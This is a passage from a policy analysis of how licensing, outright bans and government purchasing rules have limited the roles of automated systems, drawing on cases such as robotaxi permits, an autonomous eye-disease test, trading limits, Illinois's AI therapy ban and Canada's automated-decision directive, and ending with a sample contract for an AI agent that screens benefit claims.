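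Exit clauses in contracts can guarantee notice, the return of data and help with the transition. European financial rules that took effect in 2025 also require banks to keep tested plans for leaving suppliers of critical technology. These plans take staff time, and keeping a second supplier ready means testing and securing two systems. StateChat's quick switch suggests that this extra work can be worthwhile. Michael himself called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model".

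These clauses mainly protect against a bad supplier. An organisation could test whether it can do without AI altogether by switching the system off for a day, without warning staff, and counting the tasks they finish and the mistakes they make. It should start with work that can wait until the next morning.

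## What licensing and outright bans have achieved

Robodebt ran for years partly because nobody outside the responsible departments had the power to stop it. Licensing gives that power to a regulator, which decides in advance what a system may do and can withdraw permission if the operator breaks the terms. A ban rules out a use altogether. Governments imposed both kinds of limit on automated systems well before today's AI models, so there is a record of which limits lasted.

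### Self-driving cars

Regulators approve a self-driving car only for its operational design domain, a set of roads and conditions such as certain districts, speeds, hours and weather. A car approved for city streets up to 45 miles per hour may not use a motorway, even if it could do so safely. Engineers grade these cars on a different scale from the five levels for AI agents. At Level 2 on the car scale, a person must watch the road and be ready to take over, while a Level 4 car needs nobody watching as long as it stays within its domain.

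California permits autonomous vehicles in stages. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to carry the public. To charge fares, it needs separate approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), sets out the rules the agency adopted in April. An ordinary car must cover 50,000 miles at each testing stage, and its maker must submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV's rule text requires test miles throughout the intended domain, so a company should not be able to qualify for central San Francisco by testing only in a quiet suburb.

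A robotaxi company in California must also seek a modified permit before it makes any of seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Each modification requires more test miles and documents. By contrast, a software company can usually widen an AI agent's role with an overnight update, without applying for permission.

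Alphabet's Waymo went through the stages in order. It logged more than 13 million test miles and won seven approvals between 2014 and 2023 (Reuters, *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits*, 2026). The last of these let it charge for driverless rides. Its role has widened quickly since then. In August 2026 California let it enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, 2026). By September it served 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October it began adding nearly 250 square miles across five service areas (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

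Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record so far. Waymo's own researchers, led by Kristofer Kusano, compared the cars' first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The figure is uncertain because such crashes are rare, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the permits from that of the company's own caution.

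Keeping cars to approved streets did not prevent every failure. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Dispatchers rang Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message.

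### Losing a licence

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), lost its permit after a series of incidents in 2023. In August the state approved round-the-clock commercial service, and within days Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews and getting stuck at junctions. At the time, the DMV could formally only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet.

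The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise never got the permits back, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024. Licensing worked in this case because the cars were in plain view, the state had only one company to deal with, and that company couldn't operate without its permit. But the regulator had relied on the company for the video, and might have learned the full story too late if nobody else had had a copy.

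The new rules let the DMV restrict a company's fleet, or limit where, when, how fast and in what weather it drives, without ending its service. A regulator with only one drastic penalty will often hesitate to use it, so the smaller penalties may make the DMV more likely to enforce its limits. The rules look weaker on traffic violations. Police can now issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the notice carries no set penalty. The officer leaves it in the car, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV. Police need not send the DMV a copy, so if the company lost the notice, the DMV might never learn of it.

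### Tesla's different routes

Tesla long avoided the later stages of California's permit process. By February 2026 it held only the entry-level permit, had not applied for another, and had logged no autonomous test miles in the state for six years. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, had been saying for over a year that driverless service in California was months away. Much of Tesla's $1.5 trillion market value rested on hopes for driverless cars, so it had good reason to run them without the required permits. But its "robotaxi" service around San Francisco kept human drivers at the wheel, using Tesla's driver-assistance software.

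In New York, whether a car needs a self-driving permit depends partly on what the company claims its software can do. Tesla claimed less than Waymo and faced far less scrutiny for similar-looking cars on the same streets. Its Cybercabs appeared there in 2026 with steering wheels and drivers, and the city classed them as Level 2, so they needed no permit. *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that city officials contacted Tesla only after spotting the cars on the street. Waymo's cars also had a person behind the wheel, but Waymo called its system Level 4, so it needed city and state permits, submitted ten reports and met officials more than 20 times.

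A product's name can also undermine a human check. In October, Tesla renamed its "Full Self-Driving" software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, according to *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026). A Level 2 car depends on its driver's attention for safety, and a driver who believes the car drives itself has less reason to watch the road.

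Texas requires much less of operators than California does. Operators certify that their own vehicles meet the requirements, pay no fee, and receive an authorisation that does not expire (Texas DMV, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*). The state began enforcing the authorisation requirement around the start of June 2026 (Texas DMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026). It may act against an operator only when a vehicle's driving could cause serious bodily injury (Texas DMV, *SB 2807 LE Handout*). Vehicles that stalled across a city during a blackout would probably not meet that threshold unless they delayed an ambulance.

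On 3 September, Tesla launched a driverless service in Austin with the Cybercab. The version used there has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla had 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas at the time, 45 of them Cybercabs, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and on the day of the launch the federal regulator opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified a car without manual controls. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles involved at an estimated 1,000. Tesla's fleet had by then driven about one million miles unsupervised, about 200 million fewer than Waymo's, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

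Tesla asked Nevada for permission to run up to 5,000 robotaxis around Las Vegas. An interim order of 27 July allowed ten, only along the Strip, and barred passenger trips on roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour, as Popa reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* (2026). On 20 August the state approved up to 5,000 for the first year, still subject to an approved operational design domain (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026). A limit that a regulator sets case by case can change within weeks, and the number matters less than the evidence the regulator asked for before changing it.

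California has also let AI take a larger role in driving. It barred driverless vehicles of more than 10,000 pounds until April 2026, then opened a staged permit process for heavy trucks that requires ten times as many test miles as the process for lighter vehicles. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits to test heavy trucks in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules. Staged permits slow the growth of AI's role and give the public a chance to object at each step, but they do not keep that role small permanently.

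### A device that diagnoses eye disease alone

In medicine, the equivalent of an operational design domain is the intended use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a device for a stated purpose, group of patients and setting. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to give a diagnostic result without a doctor interpreting the image. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness.

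A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes with a specified camera. If the pictures are good enough, the software returns either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months. The FDA approved the software for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The approval excluded pregnant patients and people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, who need a full examination anyway.

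Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues tested the system on 900 people at ten primary-care clinics. It caught 87.2% of the patients whom specialist graders judged to have more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest, exceeding the preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. In a clinic with 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had the disease, a system this accurate would find 87, miss 13, and send about 84 people without it to a specialist. Nearly half of the referrals would be unnecessary, but each would lead to only one eye examination. Most of the 13 missed patients would be screened again a year later, though a few might lose sight in the meantime. The FDA could do without human review partly because the role leaves so much room to correct mistakes.

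Uptake was slow. Kevin Wu, James Zou and others searched a large database of American insurance claims and found about 15,000 for this kind of AI eye test up to mid-2023, though some 38 million Americans have diabetes. This fits the Knight First Amendment Institute essay's prediction that safety rules would slow AI's spread wherever mistakes have serious consequences. But insurers had no billing code for the test until 2021, and clinics had to buy cameras and find staff time, so much of the delay may have had little to do with safety.

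### Whether off-label use undoes the boundary

American doctors may use an approved medical device off-label, meaning for a purpose the FDA hasn't approved. The FDA controls what the maker sells and how it advertises, but leaves medical judgment to the doctor. Drugs are often used off-label too. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that 21% of office-based doctors' prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that about three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support.

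IDx-DR leaves less room for off-label use. A doctor could photograph a 15-year-old's eyes with it, but could not get it to look for glaucoma or recommend a drug, because the software can produce only a few set results. Its design therefore limits its use more tightly than the law does. Off-label use can also be worthwhile. Risa Wolf and colleagues tested the system on people aged 8 to 21, who were outside the approved age range. Everyone offered the AI test completed a diabetic eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those whom clinics referred to a specialist as usual.

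The maker of a general-purpose chatbot may sell it as a writing assistant, but nothing in the product stops users from asking about a mole, a chest pain or a child's fever. Since the FDA looks mainly at the purpose the maker declares, most of this medical use would be off-label from the start. Approval based on intended use would therefore limit how the maker advertises the chatbot far more than it would limit the role the chatbot fills.

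### Airliners with one pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on an airliner. Manufacturers including Airbus have explored "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Airlines could then carry fewer relief pilots on long routes. The autopilot already does most of the flying during the cruise, so automation would take on few new tasks, but the pilot monitoring it would no longer have a colleague checking their work.

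The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on having only one pilot at the controls from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In results published in 2025, the researchers could not show that this would be as safe as having two with current cockpits. A lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and a resting colleague who had to take over would be groggy for the first minutes. Two pilots also catch each other's mistakes, and a toilet break becomes a safety problem when only one is on duty.

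EASA did not go ahead with the change and turned to smarter cockpits that might one day justify it. The limit stayed in place because those who wanted the wider role had to prove it was safe. For most AI agents the burden of proof is reversed, and a firm may drop human review unless someone else shows that doing so is dangerous.

Requiring two pilots also adds little to the cost of flying. If a second pilot costs an airline $200 an hour and the plane carries 300 people, removing that pilot saves each passenger about 67 cents an hour. Pilots' unions, which had an interest in jobs as well as safety, campaigned hard against the change. But an airline that keeps two pilots is unlikely to lose its customers over 67 cents, especially when every European rival must do the same. This is good evidence that competition doesn't always remove the human check, at least where one regulator binds all the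 competitors.

### Trading without human review

Trading software buys and sells shares too fast for a person to approve each order, so American regulators rely on automatic limits instead. Since 2011, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to check every order automatically against preset limits on price, size and the firm's total exposure before sending it. If a firm has a limit of $10 million and has already committed $9.8 million, the software should refuse an order for another $500,000. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

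Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, shows what can happen when trading limits are not connected to the system that sends orders. In the summer of 2012, Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one. When trading opened on 1 August, customer orders activated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders because it could no longer detect when the customer orders had been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

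According to the SEC's account, Knight's safeguards were only partly in place. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but they were not set up as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had never connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Staff trying to fix the fault removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which spread the problem. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, so most of the loss was permanent.

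In the refund model, a company that bears the whole loss has good reason to take care. Knight bore almost all of its loss and needed a rescue within days, yet the risk of such a loss had not led it to enforce a limit it had already chosen. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule. The fine was small compared with the trading loss, but the case showed other brokers that setting a limit without enforcing it would not satisfy the regulator.

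In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and instead created an order for $444 billion. The bank's hard limits blocked $255 billion of it. The rest reached a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader was able to dismiss them all. The hard limits stopped the part of the order they covered, while the warnings depended on one person reading them carefully. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

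Circuit breakers protect the market rather than the firm. Under a system introduced in 2013, American exchanges reject trades outside a price band, normally 5% either side of the recent average for a large company. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. But on 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 trading pauses made it harder for traders to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

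These limits work however fast an agent acts, unlike approval requests, but they require something simple to count. A broker can add up dollars and shares, but no similar count would detect an agent's bad legal advice.

### Illinois's ban on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act banned anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing or notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI records the session. The AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions, and the therapist must approve any treatment plan it drafts. The state's professional regulator can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

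The Illinois ban is binding law, and it changed some companies' behaviour within weeks. That September, the Associated Press reported that the therapy app Ash had blocked users in the state. Another company, Earkick, stopped describing its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor" and began calling it a "chatbot for self care".

The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. General chatbots not marketed as therapists also fall largely outside it, as the Associated Press noted, although many people talk to them about their mental health. The ban is therefore most effective at stopping licensed therapists from handing clients over to software, since the state already knows who they are and can discipline them. It does least for lonely people who use ordinary chatbots, though they were probably part of the reason for passing it. If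 an app that suits them leaves the state, they may turn to a chatbot with fewer safeguards for such conversations.

### Declarations about weapons

The United States and China have no binding agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not provide for inspections or penalties, and either government could change its policy without telling the other.

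The statement may hold anyway, because neither leader has much to gain by breaking it. A president who handed the launch decision to software would give up personal power and risk a war over a software fault. The temptation is greater for a country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to pass on launch orders in that event, though by most accounts it left the last step to officers in a bunker. The statement also covers only the final decision. If an AI system assessed the radar data and advised that missiles were on their way, a president with ten minutes to respond would formally be in control while relying almost entirely on the machine.

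After 13 years of discussion, governments decided at a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The decision does not yet restrict any weapon. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

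In 1995 the same UN forum produced a binding ban on laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had come to depend on them. Armies had other ways to disable an enemy, and the ban left them free to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance. Autonomous weapons are much harder to ban. Armed forces already use many drones, and because an enemy can jam the radio link to a human pilot, they have a reason to let the drone choose its own target. An inspector could recognise a blinding laser by its design, but software may be the only difference between a drone that needs a person's order to attack and one that doesn't.

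### The conditions general-purpose AI meets

The limits that held shared several conditions. Outsiders could see the restricted use, or at least its effects. The regulator had few operators to watch, and each had a licence or a business to lose. People also had a tolerable substitute for what the limit took away.

| Use | Can outsiders see it? | Operators | What a violator could lose | Substitute |
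|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | Yes, on the street | A few companies | The permit, and with it the business | Human drivers |
| Autonomous eye test | Partly, through insurance claims | Few makers, many clinics | Approval to sell the device | Eye specialists, where patients can reach one |
| Airliner with one pilot at the controls | Yes, through crew records | Known airlines and makers | The right to fly | Two pilots, at little cost |
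| Automated trading | Yes, exchanges record each trade | Registered brokers | Market access and the firm's own money | Slower trading |
| AI therapy in Illinois | Rarely | Known therapists, countless apps | A therapist's licence, or a fine | Human therapists, often scarce |
| Autonomous weapons | Rarely, before use | Many armed forces | Little, without a treaty | Remote pilots, unless jammed |
| General-purpose AI | Rarely | A few leading developers, millions of deployers | Usually nothing specific to AI | Depends on the role |

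General-purpose AI fails the first condition most clearly. New York officials could spot a gold Cybercab on the street, but people outside a firm generally cannot see that its AI agent has begun to approve invoices. The exception is the agent's developer, who can see some of this activity in its records. A law could require developers to report it, but they would still struggle to tell whether a person had approved a payment, because they cannot see reviews inside a customer's own systems.

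The second condition holds for the few companies that train the most capable models, but not for the customers who decide what those models may do. It holds less well even for those companies when a model's weights can be downloaded, because a developer cannot take back a copy that runs on someone else's computers. Robotaxis may be moving in the same direction. AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) reports that Tesla has begun offering the car to some buyers. If thousands of owners eventually run their own cars, regulators will find them harder to supervise than three or four fleets.

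A licence deters a violation when

d × V > G

where d is the chance that the regulator finds out, V the value of what the violator would lose, and G the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a clinic would gain $100,000 by letting AI treat patients alone and would lose a licence worth $2 million. It has reason to obey if the chance of getting caught is above 5%. A company that makes an app, holds no licence and expects a single $10,000 fine would come out ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Repeated fines would change that, and so would losing access to the app stores.

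This is a reason to attach limits to existing licences. Hospitals, banks, brokers and airlines have licences they could lose, and regulators already inspect them. A bank regulator could cap what an agent may pay out in a day without first deciding whether the model is safe in general. The cap would still apply if the bank switched to another model, while approval of a particular model could be out of date within months.

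AI is easier to replace in some roles than in others. A bank can keep people in charge of large payments at modest cost, much as airlines keep a second pilot. But a town with no therapist has little to replace a therapy chatbot with. A ban there requires people to give up help they value, and they can get around it with a phone.

A boundary must also be easy to recognise. "No trips on roads with limits above 45 miles per hour" and "no more than $10 million outstanding" are clear limits. "Therapy" and "Level 2" are much more open to interpretation, and both Earkick and Tesla were able to change their standing by changing a description. Rules for AI agents will be harder to get around if they name actions that software can count or block, such as payments, deletions and messages to the public, rather than kinds of product. That works for an agent that moves money, but almost everything that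 matters about a chatbot that only talks is in the meaning of its words, which a licensing authority has no instrument to measure.

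## What government purchasing rules have achieved

A government needs no licensing authority to limit the AI it buys, because it can write the limits into the contract. It can protect the people who deal with it by attaching conditions to its own use of AI, for instance by requiring that an agent leave every refusal of a benefit to a caseworker. It can also order enough of a product that suppliers begin to sell it to everyone. Such orders could have a wider effect, because they could influence private firms whose use of AI regulators can rarely see.

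### The government's airbag cars

In October 1981, NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator, dropped a rule that would have required carmakers to provide airbags or self-fastening belts for front-seat occupants. Carmakers had little interest in selling airbags without the rule. General Motors had said airbags would not sell at $1,100 a car, and airbag suppliers were running out of contracts.

NHTSA's head, Raymond Peck, had dropped the rule but still wanted airbags in cars. Albaum (2005) recounts in *Safety Sells* that Peck asked the big American carmakers to offer them voluntarily. Only Ford was interested, partly because it was still paying for a mothballed pilot plant. Peck and Ford worked out a plan for the GSA, the federal purchasing agency, to order 5,000 compact cars with driver-side airbags.

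Ford supplied the cars in the 1985 model year. The GSA later bought another 1,500, the Defense Department took 300, and NHTSA supported fitting airbags to 539 police cars. The 1,500 cars cost $12 million, or about $8,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987).

The fleets also provided evidence about how airbags performed. By July 1987 they had covered more than 200 million miles, and airbags had inflated in 112 crashes. In 103 of these the driver had minor injuries or none, according to *Occupant Injury Patterns in Crashes with Airbag Equipped Government Sponsored Cars*. Without a matching set of crashes in cars without airbags, these figures can't show how many injuries the airbags prevented. The fleets did show that airbags rarely went off at random, which had been a common fear. NHTSA later counted 167 inflations in crashes and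 only two at other times, neither of which hurt anyone.

Few private buyers followed the government's example. Ford offered the airbag to the public for $815, and by February 1987 it had sold 749 cars with one. A new rule changed the market. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that NHTSA had not justified dropping the previous rule, and in July 1984 the transportation secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection between 1986 and 1989. Automatic belts would satisfy the rule, but carmakers got extra credit for airbags. In the 1990 model year they sold 2.3 million cars with a driver's airbag, 27% of the total.

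Albaum calls Dole's rule the most influential decision in the history of airbag regulation, and credits the federal contracts with keeping a "residual airbag industry" alive until then. The sales figures support him, though he had been an officer of an insurer that campaigned for airbags and may have been inclined to favour regulation. News stories about drivers who walked away from bad crashes also helped, and by then airbags were popular enough that carmakers fitted more than the rule required.

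The government ordered fewer than one in a thousand of the cars sold in a year. The order mattered because it paid for engineering that Ford would otherwise have put off, so a large carmaker had a working product when the rule arrived. A small order can also fail. In 1968, only one manufacturer bid to supply 3,177 government sedans. Walberg (1968), in *Government's Costly Requirements for Its Own Cars Hindering Sales*, blamed the government's special requirements, though a price limit of $1,500 a car probably also discouraged bids.

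### Green buildings in California

Better statistical evidence that public purchasing can change private behaviour comes from Californian cities that required their own new buildings to be green. Most of these rules specified LEED, a certificate that a building earns by collecting points for features such as efficient heating or bicycle racks. The rules imposed no requirements on private developers.

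In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) asked whether private developers in those cities took up LEED anyway. Cities that adopt green rules tend to be bigger, richer and greener to begin with, so a simple comparison would mislead. Simcoe and Toffel therefore grouped cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough sign of local tastes. They kept only groups that had cities both with and without a rule, which left 26 cities with a rule and 180 without. Within each group, they weighted the cities without a rule so that together they counted as much as the cities with one. If a group had two cities with a rule and ten without, each of the ten counted as a fifth of a city.

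Between 2001 and 2008, each year that a city had its purchasing rule was associated with about 2.1 more private buildings registered for LEED, which Simcoe and Toffel put at about 30% of the average city's total of 7.4. Cities that only bordered one with a rule also gained, by about 12%. The gain in neighbouring cities rules out some other explanations. For example, a city that wants green buildings might approve green projects faster, but it can't do that in another city.

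The spillover probably happened because developers and architects had been waiting for each other. A developer who wants a certified building needs people who know the standard, but an architect has little reason to study for the exam until somebody wants such buildings. A city's own projects guaranteed some work for accredited architects. The number of accredited professionals grew faster in cities with a rule, by about 22%, although that estimate is less certain.

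The result is weaker than the headline figure makes it look. When Simcoe and Toffel compared trends in the same cities before and after a rule, the increase in the adopting cities could have been due to chance, though the increase in neighbouring cities probably was not. They also counted registrations, which only declare an intention to seek the certificate. The evidence that LEED buildings save energy is mixed, so a purchasing rule can spread a label faster than the benefits the label is supposed to measure.

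They also warn against applying the result where the government buys only a small share of the product, where buyers gain little from it directly, or where standards are already settled. Governments paid for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair, and owners of certified buildings can charge higher rents. It is encouraging that standards for AI agents are as unsettled as green-building standards were in 2001. But a firm that keeps a person checking its agent's payments gets no similar benefit unless it bears the cost of the errors.

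### Accessible technology

The United States has long set conditions on its government's own use of technology through Section 508, a law that requires federal agencies to buy and use technology accessible to people with disabilities. Its requirements are detailed and testable. For instance, a picture on a web page needs a text description that software can read aloud to a blind person.

A government assessment quoted in FedScoop's *Government not meeting minimum accessibility standards on federal websites, GSA report finds* found that compliance with the federal accessibility standard was "well below expectations" after more than 20 years. GSA's later *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* found that only 37% of agencies' most-viewed public web pages fully met the standard.

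In the same assessment, 48% of the 60 agencies that reported almost always put the accessibility requirements into their requests for bids, but only 30% almost always checked that what they received met them. About a quarter rarely or never checked. Agencies with stronger testing had somewhat more accessible technology, but those with stronger purchasing procedures did not have noticeably more.

Agencies reported these figures themselves, and an agency that tests widely finds more faults, so it can look worse than one that barely tests. This bias would, if anything, make testing look less useful than it is. Even so, the figures suggest that a good clause does little by itself. A supplier has little reason to spend money on meeting the clause if it expects nobody to test its product.

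About 70% of agencies set no deadline for fixing accessibility faults, but 80% to 90% of those that did said they generally met it. Faults seem to go unfixed less because they are technically difficult than because nobody has the job of following up.

### Canada's levels of impact

Canada's federal government has set conditions on its automated decisions since 2019. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes or helps to make an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a permit. Before using such a system, a department must fill in and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels.

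| Level | Typical effects of the decision | Who may decide | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system alone | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | High; hard to reverse and continuing | A person, with set points for intervening earlier | The department's top official |
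| IV | Very high; irreversible and permanent | A person, with set points for intervening earlier | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

This is close to a rule about roles, because it depends on what a decision does to someone and how easily the department can undo it, and very little on how capable the software is. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department also can't lower a system's level by adding the safeguards that level requires. Otherwise, a department might promise human review, drop to Level II, and then no longer need the review.

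The directive also gives the government rights over software it buys. Suppliers must hand over every released version, and the government may test each one and have outsiders audit it. The department must update its assessment when a system's functions or scope change. If a tool that sorts permit applications starts rejecting them, for example, the department should record that wider role in the assessment.

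Its requirement that a person make the final decision has the same weakness as Europe's, since it sets no minimum share of errors that the person must catch. Internal reviewers also warned in an unpublished report that the rules were too narrow and risked damaging public trust, according to The Logic's *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*. For example, a system that drafts advice for ministers makes no decision about a client, so the rules would not normally cover it.

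An audit from Ontario, which has its own AI directive, gives some idea of how such rules work in practice. The province plans to use facial recognition to check the identity of people who register for online services. Its directive requires testing, but the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that the ministry had not addressed gaps in its vendor's test reports. American agencies have the same weakness when they accept a vendor's statement that its software is accessible without questioning it. One provincial audit can't show how well Canada's federal departments comply with the federal directive.

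### The American memoranda

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 governs how civilian agencies use AI, and M-25-22 governs how they buy it.

M-25-21 focuses on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses qualify, including decisions about who may receive federal benefits. For these uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and train the system's operators. It must also arrange human oversight, give people a way to appeal, and seek the views of users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply and were then supposed to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet these requirements.

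Canada has four levels, while OMB has a single threshold. An agency that wants less work therefore has a strong incentive to argue that its system is not a "principal basis" for anything. OMB also requires oversight but does not require a person to make the final decision. This allows both well-designed software limits and oversight that does very little.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system by finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB. Some exception like this is sensible, since a disaster agency may need a tool before it can finish an assessment. But accessibility law also allows exceptions, and about half of agencies told the GSA they had no way to track theirs.

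M-25-22 applies to new purchases from about October 2025. It tells agencies to seek terms that let them switch suppliers and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent.

Agencies began publishing their compliance plans in the autumn of 2025. Each plan lists who will approve a system and which forms they will use. Agencies also did this part fairly well under Section 508. The deadline for the required practices passed in April 2026. Six months later, the Agriculture Department's security lead made his complaint about staff cuts. Any kind of oversight needs staff, but his department may still have been complying, because the memorandum doesn't require approval of every action.

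In late October 2026, there was also no federal acquisition rule governing how agencies could use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). A purchasing office could therefore set careful limits on the AI agent it was buying while using another agent to help choose the winning bid, with no acquisition rule governing that use.

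### A contract for an agent that screens benefit claims

Suppose a state agency receives 100,000 claims a year for a disability benefit and wants an AI agent to screen them. The agent would read each claim, ask for missing documents and recommend either approval or a closer look. The worst mistake is a wrong refusal, because a claimant may miss the rent long before an appeal succeeds. Both Canada's directive and the OMB memorandum would probably treat refusals as serious decisions. The agency could write the role into the contract like this:

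| Contract term | What it secures |
|---|---|
| The agent may read the claim file and the two databases listed in the schedule. It may write only a recommendation and a request for documents. | Bounded tasks and data |
| The contractor shall give the agent no tool that can refuse, reduce, suspend or recover a benefit. | Bounded actions |
| The contractor shall not change the model or add a function, tool or data source until the agency has tested the change and approved it in writing. | A role that stays bounded |
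| The agent shall record the evidence for each recommendation, and the caseworker shall see that record and the whole file before deciding. | A monitored role |
| Each month the agency shall send 2% of claims, chosen at random, to caseworkers who cannot see the agent's recommendation. If the agent proves wrong in more than 5% of them, the agency may suspend it. | A monitored role, with a trigger for action |
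| Any claim still open after 20 working days shall go to a caseworker, whatever the agent has recommended. | Protection against refusal by delay |
| Within five working days of learning of a fault, the contractor shall list every claim the fault may have affected. | Reversible decisions |
| The agency may switch the agent off at any time, without a fee, and owes the contractor no minimum number of claims. The contractor shall return all records in a format that other systems can read. | A reversible role |
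| The contractor shall receive the last 20% of each quarter's fee only after the agency's own tests confirm that these terms are met. | A reason to comply |

The ban on refusals is the strongest term because it removes the tool from those decisions altogether. However, it doesn't prevent long delays. If the agent flags a claim for closer review and the backlog is six months, the claimant has in effect been refused, though nobody signed a refusal. The 20-day limit is meant to prevent this, but it works only if a caseworker is free to take the claim.

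A random sample of 2,000 claims a year tests the agent's recommendations against the judgment of caseworkers who have not seen them. If the agent is wrong in 5% of the sample, its true error rate is probably between 4% and 6%. At 45 minutes a claim, the sample takes 1,500 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job, and the work keeps caseworkers in practice. The sample would miss some faults. If 1% of claimants have a particular rare illness, it will include only about 20 of them, too few to reveal that the agent handles their claims badly. The agency could take a larger sample from groups it has reason to worry about.

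Switching the agent off is harder than the contract suggests, because the agency would need 40 caseworkers to replace it. The agency receives about 400 claims each working day, and a caseworker who needs 45 minutes for each can do about ten.

A contract also restrains the contractor far more than the agency. If a later director wants the agent to refuse claims, the agency can amend the contract, and the contractor will probably agree because it gets more work. Claimants usually can't enforce the contract because they didn't sign it. These terms would have done little against Robodebt, where the government itself wanted the faulty calculation. To bind the agency, a legislature would have to put the ban on automated refusals into the law that creates the benefit.

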